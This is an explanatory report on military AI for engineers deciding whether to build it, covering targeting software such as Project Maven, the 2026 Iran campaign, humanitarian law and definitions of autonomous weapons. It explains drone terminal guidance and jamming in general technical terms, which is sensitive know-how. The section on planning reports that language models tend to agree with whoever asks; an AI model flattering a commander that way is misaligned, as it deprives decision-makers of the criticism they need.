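# Military AI and the engineers who build it: uses, reasons to take or refuse the work, and rules

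## What military AI is and who builds it

Military AI is machine learning and related software that armed forces use for any purpose, from ordering spare parts to guiding weapons. Private companies write much of it, and the engineers they employ are mostly civilians. Any of them may have to decide whether to build software that armed forces will use, and on what terms. That choice depends partly on moral views about war, but also on what the software does, at what point a person still decides, what the law requires of that person, and who the employer's customers are.

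### Trained models

In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules that a computer follows. In machine learning, a person writes a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a program, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Developers cannot easily specify the trained model's behaviour in advance, because it depends on the data and the adjusted numbers. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) concludes that buying a model is more like paying for a continuing service than buying a finished product. An armed force that adopts a model therefore needs engineers long after delivery.

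A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, usually with a score for how well the label fits. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose image-recognition software can lock on to fixed targets in an emergency without an operator. The software was trained on more than 800,000 frames. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate that this many frames would fill less than ten hours of film, and they question whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the people inside a vehicle. The comparison is rough, since well-chosen stills vary more than consecutive film frames do, but the concern is sound because a classifier's accuracy depends on the range of examples it was trained on.

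A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes text and often images and produces an answer piece by piece, each a likely continuation of what came before. It can summarise reports, write code and answer questions. When developers connect it to other software so that it can carry out a series of steps by itself, they call it an agent. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says that such models are right most of the time but not always.

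Engineers can score a classifier against labelled pictures, but open-ended prose is harder to score. In the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*, Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting specialist, warns that without special training, a general model such as Meta's Llama does not interpret "destroy" as the Army does. The Army's definition includes keeping a target from its main function for the rest of a mission. Stronger models may well give the correct definition, since many doctrine manuals are public, but they can still misapply it, and fluent writing makes such mistakes hard to spot.

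The label "AI" covers classifiers, language models and many other systems. Wood and colleagues cite the defence analyst Paul Scharre's comparison of AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and argue that a criticism of one system often does not apply to another. A program that predicts when aircraft parts will break may miss the worst faults, because an aircraft lost in a crash often leaves no data to train on. Facial recognition can mistake one person for another. Software that scans intercepted speech can flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. The harm from an error depends on how the system is used. A false match may lead to someone's death if it appears on a list of proposed targets, but only wastes an analyst's time in an archive of old photographs.

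Many of these programs are decision-support systems, which gather, rank or recommend and leave the decision to a person. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes newer versions that incorporate general-purpose models and serve commanders at every level. Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision-support systems have drawn comparatively little scrutiny. Most of the debate has concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them.

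### The targeting cycle

Armed forces divide an attack into a series of steps, which soldiers call the targeting cycle or the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's doctrine manual *AFDP 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps for targets that emerge during an operation: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Army teaches a similar process in four steps.

Finding means detecting something that may be a target and nominating it for a closer look. Classifiers can search more video than people could watch. Chatham House cites Ukraine's deputy defence minister, who said in 2025 that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month. Fixing means confirming what the object is and exactly where it is, usually by combining data from several sensors. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, sells the Army a truck called TITAN that combines such data near the front. Tracking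 means keeping the object in view. If the sensors lose it, the staff may have to fix or even find it again, so software that follows a vehicle across changing images saves them work.

The step that the manual calls "target" is often the longest. Staff decide what effect they want, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. They also check the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, and obtain approval. Crifasi suggests that optimisation software could match weapons to targets. Software can also be used to reduce the risk to civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches reports and other unstructured data for signs of civilians near a proposed target.

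Engaging means confirming that the target is hostile and sending the order to whoever operates the weapon. At this stage, software can be built into the weapon itself. For instance, the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a module that steers a drone through the last part of its flight if jamming cuts the link to its pilot. Assessing means comparing the damage with the intended effect and deciding whether to strike again. Image-analysis models can help with the comparison.

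Software fits into all six steps largely because people had already worked them out. Georgia Tech (2026) traces the American use of AI in targeting to decades of trial and error in gathering intelligence, weighing options and judging bomb damage. In practice, the steps overlap. An armed drone may find and fix a target almost simultaneously, and commanders can give an aircrew the authority to attack. According to the Air Force manual, a shorter cycle carries more risk because staff have less time to coordinate and check.

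### The person in the loop

The usual vocabulary for human control describes a person as in, on or out of the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) takes its definitions from the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War.)

A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that a person has selected. Many guided missiles work this way, including the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. As *Principles into Practice* describes it, the pilot detects an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of air, switches on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it.

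With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets while an operator watches and can halt it. Some defences against incoming rockets and missiles have such a mode, because a person could not approve each shot in time. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation. Reitinger, in *Warfare*, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. A commander could still switch that gun off, and Reitinger concludes that the difference between "on" and "out" is one of degree. An operator who can stop a weapon but has only two seconds to notice a mistake is, in practice, close to out of the loop.

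These terms describe weapons and fit decision-support systems poorly. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI tools had cut work that took hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but neither shows how much checking people did before they decided. According to Wood and colleagues, the way software presents a recommendation can also make people more likely to accept it.

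### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies whatever tools an attacker uses. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes that law, explains its three basic rules for attacks in *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017). A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I, sets out these rules, which are also binding as customary law in wars between states and in civil wars.

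The principle of distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object becomes a military objective when it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage at the time, so a civilian train that carries weapons may qualify. If there is doubt about a building such as a school, the treaty requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian. A classifier that can recognise a train therefore can't determine from that alone whether the train may be bombed, because the answer depends on what it is carrying at the time.

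Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The rule sets no fixed ratio of harm to advantage, so even if software estimates how many people are in a building, someone has to judge how much the advantage is worth.

The duty to take precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. If it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must call off the attack. A tool that improves verification can help a commander meet this duty, but one that rushes staff through verification can make the duty harder to meet.

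### The employers

Employers differ in how close they bring engineers to these decisions. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have moved closer since July 2025. That month, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, seeking their "technology and talent". Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on more than 400 pages of contract records that the news site The Intercept had sued to obtain. The labs agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". According to Biddle, all four agreements also provided for a two-way exchange of data and expertise, and Google's committed the company to informing the Pentagon's AI strategy, so the military was buying advice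 and working time as well as software. Heavy redactions in the records hide much of what the engineers went on to do.

Cloud and chip companies supply the computers that models run on. In May 2026 the U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight suppliers for its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, by then in open dispute with the Pentagon, was not among them. The terms allow "lawful operational use", which covers far more than any single project.

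Data firms connect models to military information. Palantir is the best known, and smaller ones include Primer, which analyses intercepted speech, and Vannevar Labs, which scans foreign news and other open sources for the US Marines. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Google, OpenAI to Lead Development of AI Agents for Department of Defense* describes how Vannevar's "forward deployed engineers" join particular military units to learn what tools they need. This gives them a closer view of how soldiers use their work than most civilian programmers get.

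Newer weapons makers design hardware around software. In October 2026, the American company Anduril won a US Army contract worth up to $1.8 billion to expand a battlefield command system (Ceder, 2026, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system*). A month earlier, the Army had ordered eight TITAN vehicles from Palantir and Anduril for $192 million (Lawrence, 2026, *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*). The German company Helsing has tested software that flew a Gripen fighter in mock combat against a human pilot, with a second pilot aboard the Gripen to supervise. Investment in defence start-ups reached a record in 2025 (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025*).

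Older contractors hire machine-learning engineers too. Boeing is developing the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies piloted fighters, and Lockheed Martin makes an anti-ship missile that can pick its target from a group of ships. Governments also run their own units. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds experimental work, and the US Air Force operates a system that predicts when aircraft will need maintenance.

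### How general-purpose work reaches a battlefield

Engineers at Anduril or Lockheed know that their product is for war, but an engineer at a frontier lab may contribute to a military product without having heard of it. That engineer may spend a year making a model better at reading long documents, with lawyers and students in mind, and the same improvement helps an intelligence analyst. The lab sells the model to a data firm, which builds it into a product that military officers use to ask questions. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* cites reports that Anthropic's Claude was used this way inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military targeting and intelligence platform, to process surveillance and intercepted signals.

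Civilian data can also be put to military use. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, says it has collected about 2 billion images from Russian social media. It offered its system to Ukraine, where likely uses include identifying the dead and screening people at checkpoints. Neither the people in the photographs nor the programmers who built the photo-sharing sites had agreed to this use. A DARPA programme also used commercial games such as *StarCraft II* to train software that looks for unconventional strategies.

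An employer can also change after an engineer joins. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a letter to the Pentagon that SpaceX now includes xAI, so people who joined a chatbot company work for a rocket maker that supplies classified networks. Once a general model is available across an armed force, its makers cannot foresee most of its uses. More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, in its first five months. An engineer who works on general models therefore cannot keep their work out of military use just by avoiding weapons projects. The employer would have to limit what it sells, or the engineer would have to work elsewhere.

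Engineers have responded to military AI work in three broad ways. Some take it because they think that their country or its allies need it and that capable, careful people should do it. Others refuse because they expect the software to contribute to wrongful killing or do not trust those who will control it. A third group will build for armed forces only within limits, such as a ban on certain uses. They must then find out whether the customer, which has its own lawyers and secret networks, will keep to those limits.

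## What armed forces use machine learning for

Most people who use AI in an armed force use it for work common to large organisations, such as drafting documents. Other uses are more closely tied to attacks, but even software used far from the fighting can lead to deaths, for example if a wrong supply forecast leaves a unit without ammunition.

### Maintenance and supply

Predictive-maintenance models use sensor readings, such as an engine's heat and vibration, along with flying hours and repair records to estimate how likely each part is to fail within a given period. Mechanics receive a list of parts to inspect or replace early. Supply models use past consumption and planned operations to forecast how much fuel or ammunition a unit will need. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the US Defense Logistics Agency cites over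 200 uses for AI and has 55 models at various stages of deployment.

A false alarm wastes a part and some of a mechanic's time, while a missed fault can bring down an aircraft. The Pentagon acknowledges that its supply software lags behind its targeting software. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but had not yet connected its supply data all the way back to procurement. Stanley also questioned whether American supply chains could sustain a campaign like the one in Iran for months or years.

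### Office work, code and secrecy

The Pentagon opened its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. Staff type a request or upload documents, and a commercial language model writes the text they need. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one such use. The platform began with Google's Gemini, and the department added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the department made them available to its whole workforce.

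By September 2026, 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes these figures from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official. Staff had also built 100,000 agents on the platform. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week, reports a higher official figure, which is hard to reconcile with Mazol's total unless the two officials were counting different things.

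A mistake in a memo does little harm if a reader catches it, but an invented figure in a report to Congress could mislead the people who oversee the armed forces. Mistakes will matter more as the Pentagon carries out its plan to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, because staff there handle operational plans as well as correspondence.

Language models also write software. A programmer describes a change, and the model reads the existing code and writes new code. Errors in the new code may leave bugs or security holes in systems that soldiers depend on. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 encourage this use but treat the model's code as "unverified input". The code must pass the same reviews and security tests as handwritten code, and a person must approve any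 change that affects safety or security. Teams must record which models and versions they used, and developers remain "fully accountable" for the result.

In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a trial of AI for deciding how secret information is. The Air Force's ACME software is meant to replace a manual process in which hundreds of officials make the original decisions, often with outdated guidance. The department also has a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) cites the analyst Josh Wallin on the risks of mistakes. An adversary may learn of a plan or a capability if the software rates a document too low, and allies who need the information may not get it in time if the rating is too high. Even correct decisions carry some risk, because an adversary can piece together a secret from several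 individually harmless releases.

### Translation, intelligence and cyber operations

Armed forces use machine learning to transcribe intercepted speech, translate it and search the text for names, places or topics. An analyst receives the transcript with certain passages marked. RUSI notes that sparse and scattered data make this harder in classified settings than in civilian ones. If a model drops a "not", the transcript can show a refusal to attack as a plan to attack.

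The main problem with images is their volume. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its pictures. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites this estimate to explain why the Pentagon turned to computer vision, the branch of machine learning that finds and labels objects in pictures. A computer vision model can count the vehicles in a depot or flag a new building. If it misses something, analysts may never look at that image.

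In cyber defence, a model learns what is normal from records of network activity and raises an alert when something departs from it. Too many false alarms can lead staff to ignore real ones, and an automatic response to a false alarm may cut off legitimate users. Language models can also search code for flaws, which helps defenders repair a system and attackers break into it. RUSI mentions defensive work in government security centres but describes no offensive operation. According to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that American cyber and space units were the "first movers" in the attack on Iran in February 2026. He did not mention any use of AI in their part of the operation.

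### Planning and training

Planning software uses the positions of forces, their supplies, the terrain and the commander's aim to propose courses of action, estimate how each might turn out and rank them. In training, similar software generates scenarios for staff to work through. RUSI reports that under the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, exercises that do not use AI are subject to review by the department's cost directors.

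Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, says that the American command for the Indo-Pacific is beginning to ask models whether a plan would work. She adds that models tend to agree with whoever is asking (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). A commander who already favours a plan may therefore get encouragement when they need criticism. A bad plan can lead to more deaths than a bad strike, even if no model has picked a target.

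### How Project Maven grew

Recommending targets is the most lethal of these uses, apart from weapons that select targets autonomously. The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up in April 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said analysts spent 80% of their time on mundane tasks, according to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, an essay critical of the system.

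Project Maven first used a computer-vision model to draw labelled boxes around objects, such as vehicles and people, in drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its staff protested. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, also wanted a digital battlefield map on which a user could click a white dot, get its coordinates and target it. He took the idea to Palantir, which already sold software for combining data. Project Maven still develops vision models, and the Maven Smart System displays their results alongside other intelligence.

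The 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation, tested the system from 2020 in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. CSIS quotes an assessment that a cell of roughly 20 people using it matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. The assessment compared an exercise with a war, and it measured output more than whether the targets were the right ones. By 2024, according to Artificial Bureaucracy, the goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

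The system had a harder test after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Manson recounts that the vision models had not been adapted to snow or tanks, so American officers asked suppliers such as Microsoft and Amazon for better ones, and engineers retrained the models overnight on fresh satellite images. The Americans passed what they found to Ukraine as "points of information", a phrase they chose to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. Ukraine sometimes responded within seconds of an American detection.

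Maven then spread quickly. A five-year contract in May 2024 extended it to thousands of users at five American commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). It had over 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The last two figures come from Mazol and roughly fit Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent budget item, and in October the Marine Corps widened its access, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

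### From a sensor to a commander's screen

Suppose a drone films a truck carrying a missile launcher as it leaves a shed. A vision model labels the truck and scores how well it matches the label, and the truck appears inside a yellow box on the analyst's screen.

Maven places this detection on a map with whatever else the military knows about the area. The system at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data in 2024, which may include radar, intercepted signals, satellite pictures and written reports. In a process called data fusion, the software works out which data concern the same object. If a radio signal and a truck appear in the same place at nearly the same time, they may belong together. A correct match strengthens the identification, but a wrong one can attach a soldier's radio to a farmer's vehicle, and the combined record then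 looks more convincing than either piece of evidence alone.

An analyst checks the label and can reject it. If the analyst accepts it, three clicks turn the detection into a formal entry in the targeting process, Artificial Bureaucracy reports. The entry moves from left to right through columns that represent stages of review, like a task in project-management software. Staff can sort entries by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. The ranking depends on the commander's priorities, so a high rank does not make a target lawful.

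The system then helps to pair the target with a weapon. An algorithm compares the available aircraft, missiles and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. It also factors in stocks and how a weapon has performed against similar targets, according to a Guardian report summarised in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. An officer chooses from the resulting ranked list. Depending on who is using the system, the choice goes to someone else for approval or straight to execution. After the strike, drones and satellites photograph the site. The system can use damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

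Before Maven, the same work took eight or nine separate systems, and staff moved detections between them by hand. Joining the systems removes copying mistakes and delay but does not correct false entries in the data. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) links an American strike on a school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, to a record that still listed the building as part of a military base.

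Most of what outsiders know about these steps comes from Palantir's demonstrations, officials' presentations and training material. Commanders may set the system up differently in a real operation, with more or fewer checks.

### What language models add

In late 2024, Palantir connected language models to Maven, which already had vision and data-fusion software. The first was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since moved to replace. Users can ask it for answers and summaries or build assistants for particular tasks. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time, such as a convoy that keeps returning to the same place. Another tool helps staff check which intelligence they may share with each ally.

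Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. The Washington Post reported that the system had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, with coordinates and priorities, and Klare says Maven and Claude together generated ranked lists. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that makes the other parts easier to use and does not recommend targets. Artificial Bureaucracy argues that attention to the chatbot has distracted people from the older software that matters more.

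These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because "the system" can mean all of Maven. A language model that turns an officer's request into a search of the target database would affect which entries the officer sees, without detecting any targets itself. It could err by omission, for example by leaving a report of nearby civilians out of a summary. CSIS cites an unnamed official's estimate that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. No published test supports either figure, and both measure speed, not accuracy.

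### The 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Caine said that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) put the total for 38 days at more than 13,000. Central Command published interim totals in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026). Dividing the increase between successive totals by the number of days between them gives a rough daily pace.

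| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 13 | about 5,000 | about 420 |
| Days 14 to 29 | about 5,000 | about 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | about 2,000 | about 220 |

The averages are approximate because the official totals are rounded, and they don't show busy nights, including one near the end with more than 800 strikes. Even so, the pace was clearly highest on the first day. The attackers may have prepared many targets in advance, but surprise and the number of aircraft ready to fly could also explain the early peak.

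Caine confirmed that planning against this set of targets had taken "months, and in some cases, years" and said that strikes in roughly the first two days had hit "hundreds of pre-planned targets". In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said that fixed sites usually come from lists the military has built up over decades and that AI mostly helps with moving or unknown targets. The news site Hvylya reported that Israel's military also said it had spent "thousands of hours" working with the Americans on a bank of targets.

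No official has said how many of the first day's 1,000 targets were on such lists. For the whole campaign, the Department of War counted 4,000 "dynamic" targets, which emerged once aircraft were in the air. The other 9,000 or so, nearly 70%, were identified before takeoff, though some of those may have been found during the war, a day or two before the strike. The planned share was probably higher than 70% on the first day, since there had been no time to find new targets between missions, but this is an inference.

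Staff could have used Maven to build the lists of planned targets, check them against new pictures or match them with weapons. But because the targets were planned, the 1,000 strikes don't measure how many targets the software found in a day. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven but does not show how it reached that figure.

During the war the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026). In September, Stanley credited the system with helping to strike the 13,000 targets and called the result "magic on the battlefield". Stanley's office oversees Maven, so this is closer to a customer's endorsement than an evaluation. When the monitoring group Airwars (2026) asked the US military about an earlier strike, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.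 Without records of which strikes used AI, nobody can calculate how many of the 13,000 targets depended on the software, or compare their error rate with that of the rest.

Other campaigns offer only a loose comparison. Israel said it hit 11,000 targets in Gaza in 23 days in 2023, or about 480 a day, and 1,600 in Lebanon in a single day in September 2024, as Airwars notes. Israel has its own target-recommendation systems, so neither case shows what an air force could do without them. Armed forces may also count targets differently, with one listing a base as a single target and another listing each of its buildings.

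### Other armed forces

Ukraine's software also puts possible targets on a map, but much of the footage it searches comes from drones over a battlefield where the enemy is close and constantly moving. Ukrainian staff therefore depend less than the Americans did in Iran on lists drawn up years earlier, and a detection may be out of date within minutes.

NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025. Poland has also signed a contract for the system, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 30 November 2026). Shared software makes it easier for allies to exchange target data, but a fault in one version may appear in the others.

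RUSI names China, Russia and the United Kingdom among the countries where AI has become integral to modernising targeting. It doesn't describe any Chinese system in detail, and China has not published anything comparable to the Pentagon's demonstrations of Maven, so there is little public evidence for claims that either China or the United States is ahead.

### Where the engineers work

There appears to be no public count of the engineers working on each military use, and the number of users is a poor substitute. GenAI.mil has about 17 times as many users as Maven, but it mostly offers models that frontier labs had already built for civilian customers, so it may need fewer engineers per user. Maven requires people to connect data sources that use different formats, label images, retrain models and adapt the screens to each command. Palantir and other contractors placed engineers alongside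 soldiers during the Scarlet Dragon exercises to do some of this work.

For the 2027 financial year, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for coordinating strikes, but that figure does not separate engineers' pay from licences and computing. An engineer choosing between employers will learn more by asking which data a team handles and who uses its output than by looking at how much the armed forces spend on each use.

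## Weapons that select and attack targets on their own

Some weapons select their own targets, unlike Maven, which helps people choose them. Armed forces have used a few of these weapons for decades. Governments disagree about which weapons count as autonomous, and the definition matters to engineers because it determines which products need special approval and which a ban would cover.

### Three definitions

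The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets American policy. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can override.

The Red Cross focuses on the same two functions, selecting and attacking. Its 2021 position paper describes a weapon that strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, so the person who activates it does not choose the exact target, time or place.

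The third definition comes from government experts who meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. Their 2026 text covers only lethal systems, meaning those that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without an operator's intervention. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find it close to the Pentagon's definition apart from the loss-of-life condition.

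The table applies the wording of each definition to four weapons.

| Weapon | Pentagon | Red Cross | UN experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | Fits, but the directive excludes mines | Fits | Depends on the trigger |
| Ship's missile defence gun in automatic mode | Fits | Fits | Depends on how one reads "loss of life" |
| Loitering munition that finds its own target | Fits | Fits | Fits if it can kill |
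| Drone that locks on after its pilot chose the target | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |

A modern naval mine measures a passing ship's magnetic field, noise and effect on water pressure, and explodes if the readings match its settings, without a person choosing the ship. An older contact mine explodes when almost anything bumps into it, so it arguably does not "identify" a target as the UN text requires. The Pentagon's directive excludes both, although they work without an operator.

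The American Phalanx gun uses radar to find an approaching missile, then aims and fires while the crew supervises. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, cited it as an example of the autonomy that the US military had used "for decades" (DefenseScoop, 2023). Lundgren and Wood point out that although a missile carries no crew, debris from shooting one down can still kill people on the ground. To decide whether a weapon counts as lethal, they would rather ask whether its designers meant it to be.

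A loitering munition circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into the target. Israel's Harpy homes in on radars by itself. Its users choose the area and the kind of signal, but not the particular radar. Other loitering munitions send video to an operator who picks the target, and none of the three definitions covers these weapons.

A drone that locks on after its pilot has chosen a target resembles the AMRAAM missile, since a person selects the target and software steers. But if the software loses that target, finds a similar vehicle nearby and attacks it without the pilot's approval, the drone has selected a target itself. An engineer who decides how widely the software may search after losing a target may therefore also be deciding whether the drone is an autonomous weapon.

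### How purpose shapes the definition

Lundgren and Wood argue that a definition should suit its purpose. A geneticist may define a yellow Labrador by its genes, while a hunter may define it by its use in retrieving birds, and both definitions work. In weapons policy, however, governments can choose a definition for its political effect. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any machine could do that, so the ministry could state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. It has since relaxed the definition.

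Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard's 2022 definition is also demanding. It requires a weapon to be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and says it may also change its own rules of operation. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test such a weapon well enough to use it lawfully, so the definition itself would make these weapons unlawful. Their objection is overstated, because the definition doesn't require a weapon to change its rules, and ordinary tracking software changes its internal state whenever it updates a target's position.

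The Pentagon's and the Red Cross's definitions are too broad. If "engage" can mean sending messages, they could even cover a chatbot that picks foreign internet users and sends them propaganda. Lundgren and Wood therefore propose a short base definition that users can add to as needed. It covers machine-based weapons that, when working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Because the definition specifies working properly, a weapon doesn't escape regulation by having a fault.

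Someone writing a test plan could then add which functions are autonomous, and a diplomat worried about machines that hunt people could add whether the weapon targets people or objects. This would make discussions clearer, but diplomats would still have to agree on which additions trigger a ban.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for a wider definition that includes software directing other weapons. Under it, Maven would count if it chose targets and ordered strikes without a person. The current directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so a developer could argue that it does not cover such software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours an update, but one more limited than an overhaul.

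### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight. The Ukrainian module, for example, takes over when a drone loses contact with its pilot. A camera in the drone's nose sends video to the pilot by radio and to a small onboard computer.

In the next step, detection, a vision model like those in Maven marks objects that look like tanks, trucks or people. Simpler modules have no detection step, so the pilot places a cursor over the target.

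When the pilot confirms the choice, the software locks on. It stores a description of that patch of the picture, such as its edges and brightness, or a list of numbers that a neural network computes from it.

The software then tracks the target. In each new picture, it searches near the target's predicted position and picks the closest match to the stored description. It updates that description as the drone approaches, because the target looks larger and may turn. The software runs on board, so tracking continues if jamming cuts the radio link.

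The software steers by tracking how the target moves in the picture. If the target grows but stays at the same angle from the drone, the two are on a collision course. If it drifts to the left, the drone turns left until the drift stops. A fuse sets off the warhead on impact.

Smoke can hide the target, and a poor tracking update can shift the lock to a shadow or a neighbouring vehicle. If the link is lost, the pilot can no longer call off the attack. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, which is long enough for a civilian to walk up to the target. So even when a person chose the target, an attack that was lawful at lock-on may be unlawful at impact.

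### Why jamming favours autonomy in Ukraine

In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is beside the target, 100 metres from the drone, the jammer is 100 times closer and its signal is 10,000 times stronger when it reaches the drone. Pilots can use better antennas or switch frequencies, but each attack brings the drone closer to the jammer. Hills and the curvature of the Earth can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

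Jamming satellite navigation can also leave a drone unable to determine its position. Software can help by comparing the ground below with stored images. Both sides in Ukraine have also used drones that a pilot controls through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't disrupt. But the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag. Jamming therefore encourages militaries to make drones more autonomous, though autonomy isn't their only option.

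Saving labour is another reason to automate. CSIS reports that an attack by one small drone with a live video feed typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander. Even without jamming, an army short of soldiers would want software that lets one person direct several drones.

It is unclear how far Russia and Ukraine have gone toward such weapons. A CSIS paper describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything itself and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Ukraine's military intelligence service examined the V2U in 2025 and reported that it could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in drawing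 attention to Russian weapons, and its finding does not show how often Russian forces let the drone choose targets.

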